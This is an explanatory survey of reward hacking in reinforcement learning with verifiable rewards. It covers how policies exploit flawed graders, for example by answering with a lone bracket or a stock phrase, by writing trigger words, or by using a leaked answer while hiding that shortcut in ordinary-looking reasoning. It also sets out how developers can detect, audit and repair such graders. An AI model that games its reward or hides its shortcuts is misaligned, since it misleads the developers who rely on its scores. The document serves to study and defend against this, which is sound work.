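A benchmark score can rise even when the reward carries no information about correctness. The reward can also rise while the policy's answers get no better or get worse. This usually happens because the policy exploits a flaw in the grader, which is called reward hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy reward, which training uses, leads to poor results on the true reward, which measures what the developers want. A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that this condition is very strong. If the policy can be any mixture of behaviours, the condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any imperfect grader is therefore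 hackable in principle, so the practical concern is whether training finds the flaw.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) turns the definition into a test for a training run. Hacking has occurred between two points in training if the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct answers fell. A policy can exploit a flaw before the run meets this test. In one of the paper's three settings, some accepted answers were wrong from the start, but the shares of accepted and correct answers both kept rising.

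### Forms of reward hacking

A grading rule can be too loose. A policy trained with the substring test that accepts "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" would learn to list every plausible player. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in logic puzzles. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader applies the rule to the same trains and checks the labels, so a model can pass by naming each eastbound train. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, took such shortcuts 84 times at high reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and never at low.

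A judge can accept answers that no person would. In several experiments, policies learned to give the judge a single bracket, an empty answer or a stock phrase. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge so easily fooled by phrases that introduce reasoning that 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

The policy can also reach the right answer without solving the problem, in which case the grader makes no marking error. The miracle steps from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* are one example. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a plainer one, in which the problem's ID number revealed the answer. The model used the ID number but wrote ordinary-looking reasoning that never mentioned it.

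### Why training finds errors that tests miss

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of models' attempts to answer the questions. The set includes unusual formats and near misses, but hardly any responses consisting of a single bracket. Training produces far more responses and shifts them toward what the grader accepts.

Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of worthless answer once in 10,000 responses, and the judge always accepts it. A test set of 2,000 responses from that policy would probably contain none. A training step with 1,024 questions and 8 responses to each produces 8,192 responses, so the worthless answer would turn up in more than half of the steps. On a hard question it may be the only accepted response in its group, and GRPO then gives it the largest possible advantage. The update makes the answer more common, so later updates reinforce it more often.

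A grader's error rates can also change because the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the specificity of one reference-free judge fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it marked got stronger. That experiment involved no training, but a policy also gets stronger as it trains.

### How often rules reject correct answers

DeepSeek and many others chose rule-based rewards because they are hard to exploit, but these rewards produce false negatives, in which correct answers are marked wrong. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness* before training any models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four sets of mathematics problems and collected 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked each response against the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its marks agreed closely with those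 of two people (kappa = 0.93).

Three widely used rule-based graders had a precision of about 99% or higher, meaning that almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their sensitivity, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower. The table gives their sensitivity on answers from a strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. WebInstruct-Verified, a fifth set, has questions from physics, finance and other fields.

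| Grader | Average of the four mathematics sets | Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four for the graders | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure of 86% is the average for VERL, which mostly compares strings. The other two graders can interpret mathematical notation and did better, but they still failed on answers that depend on context. For example, a grader rejected 45° on a question that asked for an angle because the reference answer was π/4.

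Sensitivity also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often complicated expressions that rule-based graders parse incorrectly. As a policy improves during training, the grader will therefore reject a larger share of its correct answers.

Some of these failures are easy to repair. A mathematical equivalence checker is a rule-based grader that tries to recognise different ways of writing the same value. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four of them, including one that works in three steps:

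1. It compares the two strings and accepts if they are identical.
2. Otherwise it converts both to numbers and accepts if they differ by no more than 0.01%.
3. If that does not settle the matter, it uses an algebra program to test whether the two expressions are equal.

Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their value, so any rejection was an error. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for a real training run. Even so, cleaning up the text properly may help more than a cleverer comparison.

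The three-step checker also produced false positives that an average error rate would hide. Because its tolerance is relative, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems, and a policy that regularly omitted one case would still receive the reward on large counts. The other three checkers accepted none of these answers.

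### Rules and a judge in training

Huang and colleagues combined rules with a judge to recover the false negatives. Math-Verify marks every answer first, and the judge re-marks only the answers that Math-Verify rejects. Their first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training for marking. On the static test with DeepscaleR, one of the four mathematics sets, adding this judge raised sensitivity from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%.

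They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with GRPO. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with rules alone and to 57.3 with rules followed by this judge. The judge added about 26% to the training time, but training longer with rules alone did not close the gap.

Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate, but the policy learned to exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that the rules had rejected, its sensitivity rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73.

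A second grader revealed the reward hacking. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training questions and GPT-4o marked the answers. For about 450 steps, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks. Then the reward rose sharply but the marks did not. Towards the end, the marks fell steeply and benchmark scores collapsed. Most exploits were a single character, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless text.

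The same thing happened on two other sets of questions. The scores below are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks, except in the last row, which gives scores on GPQA-Diamond. In the first row, "another judge" is the small model without fine-tuning. In the other two rows, it is General-Verifier, a judge of the same size that other researchers had fine-tuned.

| Training questions | Rules alone | Rules, then another judge | Rules, then the exploited judge | Step at which the reward left GPT-4o's marks |
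|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | about 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | about 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about 200 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage. The fine-tuned judge's score of 55.6 for DeepscaleR is slightly higher than the score with rules alone, but that run later collapsed. On the science questions, the policy scored 35.9, below the 36.4 it had before training. General-Verifier's results show that fine-tuning a judge does not always have this effect.

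Even without fine-tuning, the judge accepted 24% of the empty symbols that Huang and colleagues gave it as answers, compared with 30% after fine-tuning. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. If so, a stronger policy might have exploited the judge without fine-tuning too. Exploitation also depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger, which Lyu and colleagues use to predict exploits before training.

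A third kind of judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. It was more reliable in the same setup on DeepscaleR, where its reward never differed from GPT-4o's marks by more than 0.004. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7% by step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepscaleR runs. Huang and colleagues argue that a strange answer can steer a judge's reasoning towards acceptance, and that a judge that writes no reasoning is less vulnerable to this.

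That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. xVerify also has twice as many parameters as the exploited judge, and different developers trained it on different data. One stable run is also weak evidence, because in *Checking the Checkers*, five of ten runs against a single judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The advice to avoid reasoning conflicts with the usual practice on benchmarks, where reasoning before the verdict often makes a judge more accurate, although a judge can be better at marking honest answers and also easier to exploit.

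### Learning from noisy rewards

Another line of research finds that training tolerates a lot of grading error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, grading its code by running tests. With a fixed probability, they deliberately inverted the marks for a whole group of responses, turning passes into failures and failures into passes.

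When up to 20% of groups were inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0. It was 2 points lower than the clean run at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The experiment used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, so the true loss could be larger. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

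The arithmetic explains why so much noise does so little harm. Inverting a group's marks reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*) × advantage − *p* × advantage = (1 − 2*p*) × advantage.

At a 20% error rate, the average training update still points in the right direction but is 60% as strong as in training without errors. Inverting the rewards of individual responses lowered the best score more than inverting those of whole groups. At a 10% rate, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4 with individual inversions and to 89.1 with group inversions.

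Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general account using Youden's J. If errors are random, a correct answer earns an average mark equal to the sensitivity, and a wrong answer earns 1 − specificity. The difference is J, and GRPO turns it into

average advantage of correct answers − average advantage of wrong answers = J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. As long as J is positive, correct answers gain at the expense of wrong ones and errors only slow the process down. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Experiments on programming tasks showed the predicted change at zero.

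In practice, slower learning can still mean a worse model, because training stops at some point. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy in the same experiments ended at 14.6% to 16.0% with a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Some models are also more fragile than the theory predicts. In another study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were wrong, although J was still 0.4.

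### Why repeatable errors are worse

The theory assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Under that assumption, the policy can increase its reward only by being right more often. If the grader has a blind spot and accepts some kinds of wrong answers more often than others, the policy can also increase its reward by giving more of those answers.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of ordinary wrong ones, which gives it an excellent J of 0.94. A policy with 60% accuracy earns an average reward of

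0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.574.

If the judge also accepts "{" every time, a policy that writes nothing else gets a reward of 1.0. The judge's specificity is zero on that policy's answers, but the developers measured specificity on answers that didn't include a bracket. If the judge's 1% false positives were random, a policy that was always wrong would get an average reward of only 0.01.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known. They added one flaw at a time to a perfect grader and used it to train two small models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B.

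| Flaw in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar result |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right value | Stuck below the clean level |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stuck below the clean level |
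| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

When the grader rejected correct answers for being in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both policies avoided the false negatives this way and then learned arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because they changed the rest of the response differently. A policy that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum properly, but once nearly every response earned the reward, the reward no longer pushed it to improve. With "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a method that gave wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader.

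The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. A second grader accepted only those on one side, which halved the range. It made fewer errors at the start but did more damage, probably because it pushed the policy to err in the same direction every time.

An error also does more harm if the grader accepts it on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted mistake, training cut this share to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same mistake, the share after training averaged 16%, although single runs ranged from 2% to 56%.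 All problems update the same weights, so each time the grader rejects a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. If a judge accepts a bracket as the answer to nearly any question, few questions train the model not to give it.

Some faulty graders do little harm, possibly because the policy can't learn a general way to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of reward that went to such programs did not grow in any of three model families. A bug that passes the tests for one task seldom passes those for another.

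Plesner and colleagues say that their added noise does not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with judges that predicted whether the code would pass, the policy's best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70.4 and ended at 65.2, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each figure comes from a single run, but a falling score alongside a rising reward looks like reward hacking. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for random errors, but much less securely for judges.

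### Rules, a judge or both

False negatives leave correct answers unrewarded. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, correcting the naturally occurring false negatives of a rule-based grader raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, though training with rules remained stable. False positives can do more damage because they can train the policy to do something other than answer correctly, and a policy that exploits a judge in this way can ruin a training run.

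This asymmetry depends on the errors being repeatable. For random errors, it is less clear which kind is worse. *Checking the Checkers* reports that false positives did somewhat more harm in Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of school mathematics that found false negatives more damaging.

Rules alone are the sensible default when answers are numbers or simple expressions, if the developers first fix the clean-up step. Adding a judge helps more where rules reject many correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, for example, Math-Verify rejected more than half of them. A judge alone has few advantages for this kind of question. It has to run on every response, and small judges sometimes reject simple answers that rules would accept.

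Applying rules first reduces cost and protects the easy cases, but it doesn't prevent hacking. If the rules reject an answer that is just a bracket, it still goes to the judge, which can overturn the rejection. Developers need a rule that the judge can't overturn, such as one that rejects any answer without a number or a recognisable expression before the judge sees it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge. A similar safeguard, an extra check on style, stopped this.

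Greater accuracy on a test set is a poor reason to choose a more complicated grader. xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify in its developers' tests, but according to *Checking the Checkers*, using it in training improved the model by only 0.8 points.

### Signs of hacking during a run

The reward curve alone can't reveal hacking, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the grader. Developers need a second grader, not used in training, to mark a sample of the same responses. The table lists signs of hacking and the harmless explanations to rule out.

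| Sign | Harmless explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises but the second grader's marks level off or fall | The second grader rejects a new but valid format | Read the answers on which the graders differ; if they are wrong, fix the grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| The judge overturns a growing share of the rules' rejections | The policy is solving problems with complicated answers | Have people mark a sample of the overturned answers |
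| Many answers are empty, a single symbol or the same phrase | Rarely any | Reject them with a rule and restart from an earlier checkpoint |
| Nearly every response earns the reward | The questions have become too easy | Use harder questions if the answers are right and a stricter grader if they are not |
| The policy can give the right answer after very little reasoning | The questions are easy | Look for answers that leak through the prompt or that the model has memorized |

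The grader that sets the reward and a second grader rarely agree completely, so a change in the gap between their scores is more informative than the gap's size. A reward below the second grader's score suggests that the first grader is rejecting correct answers (false negatives), and a higher reward suggests that it is accepting wrong ones (false positives).

The sample can be small. If the graders disagree on 5% of responses, 1,000 responses are enough to estimate the gap between their scores to within about 1.4 points, and 100 are enough to estimate it to within about 4.4. The gap reached about 20 points on WebInstruct-Verified, so a person marking 100 answers at each checkpoint would have seen it.

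The second grader should have different weaknesses from the first, or the same bad answers may pass both. GPT-4o was able to expose brackets and gibberish, but it is an old model, and *Checking the Checkers* reports that it accepted such worthless answers 14.6% of the time in one test. An exact grader, where one exists, avoids this problem. Arunkumar and colleagues built one for a different task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program works out exactly which facts decided each case, so the true quality of every explanation is known.

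One training grader checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to justify the decision. The policy learned to cite about eight facts when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The explanations did not get noticeably longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem. Another grader checked only whether the decision was right. Almost every response soon earned full marks, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

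For some tasks, developers can build a stricter second grader by changing the question slightly. Helff and colleagues tested a model's rule about trains by renaming the trains and applying the rule again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but one that just lists the trains' names fails. When they trained a model with the original grader, a gap between the two graders' scores appeared partway through training and kept growing. When they used the stricter grader as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

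Shortcuts to a correct answer are harder to detect, because graders that check only the answer accept them. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cuts the reasoning off at different points and measures how early the policy can earn the reward. A policy that copies a leaked answer needs only a small part of its reasoning to earn it. In mathematics, this method detected hacking over 65% better than a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. Easy questions also need little reasoning, so results should be compared across questions of similar difficulty.

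Once a policy has learned an exploit, occasional correct marks may not remove it. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader once every ten steps was enough for stalled runs to start making progress again, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Retraining the judge on the exploit helps, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that a new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Fixing the grader and returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared is usually safer than continuing the same run.

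### Effects beyond the task

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that reward hacking learned in coding tasks can spread to wider misbehaviour. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hacking in production training can generalize into broader misalignment. The Anthropic work did not show that hacking graders of short answers has the same effect. A policy that has learned to send a judge brackets may become useless at mathematics without behaving differently elsewhere, so a fall in benchmark scores would not show whether the misbehaviour had spread.

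## Testing a judge before it is used as a reward

Developers can look for a judge's blind spots before the policy finds them. An ordinary test set rarely reveals them, so this takes a separate audit with five steps:

1. Run the judge on answers with no content, paired with real questions and reference answers.
2. Record how often it accepts each one. Every acceptance is a false positive.
3. Sample the policy to see how often it produces such answers.
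4. Repair the judge, starting with the flaw that the policy is likely to find first.
5. Test the repaired judge on new empty answers and on ordinary ones.

The audit needs to use the same prompt, settings and answer-extraction code as training. Changing the prompt alone can reduce a judge's false-positive rate from above 80% to zero.

### How often judges accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a failed training run. The team was training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, when the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. As mentioned earlier, 94% of the outputs became the same two words. Nearly all the others were also phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

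Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty answers. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, three were English phrases that open a solution, and three were the word "solution" in other languages. The questions came from five datasets, three in mathematics and two in general subjects. In the table, the worst case is the highest rate for any one answer on any one dataset. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, where it was measured.

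| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

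A judge's agreement with people predicted these rates poorly. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often.

The averages can also hide a serious flaw. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten answers nearly every time, but it accepted one opening phrase on 87% of AIME problems, and a policy could earn reward with that phrase alone. GPT-4o accepted the English opening phrases 28% of the time, blanks and punctuation 10%, and the foreign words 8%.

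The rate also depends on the dataset. GPT-4o's average rate was 21.5% on school mathematics and 3.6% on AIME problems, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 4.7% and 28.2%. An audit should therefore use questions from the planned training set.

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest rate, but it hardly agreed with GPT-4o's marks on ordinary answers. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response.

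### Reasoning, voting and the question

If large judges do make this mistake, removing the question from the prompt should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two Qwen models. In a separate experiment, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The table shows the average false-positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

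| Dataset | Standard prompt | Reasoning and voting | No question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (general) | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (general) | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% |

Reasoning and voting had mixed effects. They lowered this judge's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its GSM8K result from 12.8% to 87.6%. Two Llama judges generally improved, although the larger one also got worse on GSM8K.

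The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. Voting mostly reinforces the verdict a judge already tends to give, so voting alone probably wouldn't correct a judge that is usually wrong. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.8 each time, independently, the majority of five verdicts accepts it 94% of the time, compared with 6% if the judge's probability is 0.2.

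Removing the question worked much better on mathematics and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate on every dataset. But the smaller judge still accepted one opening phrase on 22% of MATH problems, and the larger one still accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning. A judge also needs the question for some comparisons, such as the earlier one between 45° and π/4.

### Two published rates for the same judge

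Huang and colleagues, whose training runs collapsed with one fine-tuned judge, also tested judges on meaningless answers. Qwen2.5-72B had an average false-positive rate of 1.2%, compared with 66.8% in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

Most of the gap probably arises because Huang and colleagues' prompt gave this judge the reference answer and the response but not the question. The prompt also told the judge to reject nonsense, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, since Zhao and colleagues' prompt told the judge to reject anything unclear or incomplete.

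The test answers also differed. Huang and colleagues used 13 classes of answer on 471 mathematics problems. Many of these answers contain a claim that they are correct or an order to the judge, and none is just the opening phrase of a solution. Only one class, bare symbols, closely resembles answers in Zhao and colleagues' study, so it allows a fairer comparison. On the three mathematics datasets, Zhao and colleagues' results for blanks and punctuation average 69% with the question in the prompt and 1% without it. Huang and colleagues found 0.4% for bare symbols, so the two studies nearly agree when the prompts are similar.

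This also complicates a comparison within Huang and colleagues' study. Their fine-tuned judge accepted more meaningless answers than the model it was made from (18.8% against 12.3%), but only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompt instead of the fine-tuning.

A third study, *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), adds another conflicting result. It gave Zhao and colleagues' ten answers to Omni-Judge and General-Verifier on four of the same datasets. The false-positive rates were below 0.4%, even though a question counted as a failure if any of the ten answers fooled the judge. Zhao and colleagues used each specialised judge's own prompt. Li and colleagues' main test probably used a different one, because they describe a test with Omni-Judge's own prompt as a separate experiment. A published false-positive rate is of little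 use to a developer who uses a different prompt.

Averaging over a class of answers can mislead, just as averaging over prompts can. Huang and colleagues drew one symbol at random for each problem and found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of them. With the same prompt and the same 471 problems, Lyu and colleagues found that this judge accepted one bracket 69% of the time. Training rewards the exact answer the policy writes, so the audit needs an acceptance rate for each answer as well as for each class.

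### Judges released in 2026

Lyu and colleagues also tested two open models released in 2026, using one answer from each of 14 classes. Qwen3.8-27B did well, accepting an opening phrase on 1.5% of the problems and a one-word claim of correctness on 0.4%, and rejecting everything else.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also rejected almost everything, but it accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of the problems. Its average acceptance rate over the 14 classes is only about 6%. When Lyu and colleagues used it as the reward in training, whether the policy exploited it depended on how often the policy produced the bracket at the start.

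Both tests left the question out of the prompt, covered only mathematics and ran the judge with its reasoning mode off. The rates could be higher with the question included. The tests also don't show how the leading closed models of late 2026 would perform, so developers who plan to use one as a reward need to run the audit themselves.

### From false positives to exposure

A flaw affects training only if the policy triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine the judge's false-positive rate with the policy's habits in a measure they call exposure:

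exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

This is the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per step at the start of training. In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 responses per step and Qwen2.5-7B was the judge.

| Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 = 4.3 |
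| A phrase that opens a solution | 0.66% | 86% | 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 = 1.5 |

The judge accepts the phrase more often, but the bracket initially earned about three times as many rewards per step. The policy exploited the bracket first, at step 40.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses before each main run, about 5% of the number written during the run, to measure how often the policy produced each pattern. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, its exposure would be at most 0.19, even if the judge always accepted it. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs, so the sample was large enough.

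Larger training batches need more care because a rare pattern has more chances to be rewarded. With 8,192 responses per step, as in Huang and colleagues' runs, a pattern missing from the same sample could still be rewarded up to six times in each step. The level of 1.92 may not apply to batches this large, because each response has less influence on the update.

### The test of exposure

The policy in this study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rarely wrote meaningless answers by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 classes. At that rate, exploitation would not have started within the 300 steps of a run, so Lyu and colleagues seeded the patterns.

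They first fine-tuned three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with meaningless ones. Each pattern of meaningless answer made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. How often the policy produced a pattern was therefore independent of how often a judge accepted it.

The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four of them each marked six runs, with three policies on hard problems and the same three on easy ones. The other three judges each marked three runs on hard problems. The remaining three runs were controls, using policies without seeded patterns. A problem counted as hard if the original policy solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. A hidden rule-based grader also checked the answers, but its marks were not used as a reward. Lyu and colleagues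 counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that showed the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that came first was the one with the highest exposure, which is how often the policy produced a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 runs, and the one that the policy produced most often came first in 2. In 5 runs, the pattern that came first led on neither factor.

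All 12 of these runs used hard problems. None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted meaningless answers about equally often on both sets, but a false positive on a hard problem earns a larger advantage.

Accuracy on ordinary answers, the usual measure of a judge's quality, was misleading in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Their fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers than the model it was made from (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in only one.

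An obvious weakness of the main runs is that meaningless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues did six further runs with only two seeded patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different winner than one of its two factors did alone. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. It also gave a rough forecast of timing, because the step at which exploitation began in the main runs was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. For the bracket, the forecast was step 62, with a range from 33 to 117.

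### Where exposure is a poor guide

Exposure describes the policy only at the start of training, so it doesn't predict later exploits. In the run with the bracket, the opening phrase began to spread quickly at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by step 300.

This happens because a pattern spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in its group. At first the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns spread. Once bracket responses made up most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards their rate of 69%. The phrase could still spread because the judge accepted it 86% of the time.

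The same reasoning explains the one wrong prediction in another test. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern and predicted which of the others would win. They were right three times. The fourth time, the judge accepted the predicted winner 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary output 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage and did not spread. A better score therefore replaces the acceptance rate in the formula with the difference between the two rates:

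how often the policy produces the pattern × (acceptance of the pattern − acceptance of all responses).

Lyu and colleagues also divide this by the standard deviation of the marks. Their version ranked every winner first in the main and two-pattern runs and worked better on easy problems.

The evidence is also limited because all the runs used one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that earlier studies had already published. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy. Seeding doesn't show how often such patterns would arise naturally, and a stronger policy may find flaws outside the 14 classes.

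An audit with empty answers also misses triggers inside genuine attempts to solve the problem. Egashira and colleagues added such triggers to a perfect grader and found that the outcome depended on how often responses contained the trigger at the start and whether those responses were better or worse than average. They measured response quality by averaging the advantages that those responses would have earned from a perfect grader.

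A trigger in worse-than-average responses led to collapse if it was frequent and faded away if it was rare. But even a rare trigger in better-than-average responses could spread along with the correct answers, and accuracy then stopped improving. A low starting frequency is therefore less reassuring for the second kind of trigger. To find such triggers, developers need to mark a sample of the policy's ordinary responses reliably and look for features that the wrongly accepted answers share.

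Some apparent false positives in that sample may be correct. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that had passed the tests used in training but failed stricter ones. Only 48% were definitely wrong. In other cases, the stricter test was faulty or used an input that the task did not allow, or the program ran out of time.

### Repairing the judge and testing it again

The easiest repairs are to remove the question from the prompt, where the task allows it, and to reject known meaningless answers with a rule. But rejecting one pattern does not make the judge safe. In two of Lyu and colleagues' four runs, the rule rejected the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy exploited a different pattern, the same one as without the rule. In the other two, the rule rejected the pattern that the policy had previously exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10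 and 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another pattern. Developers should recalculate exposure after each repair and continue until no remaining pattern has high exposure.

Retraining the judge is a more thorough fix. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 marked answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each question and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original set and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

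The average false-positive rate fell to 0.1% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 0.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so the training had not made it reject ordinary correct answers much more often. None of the ten test answers was in the training data.

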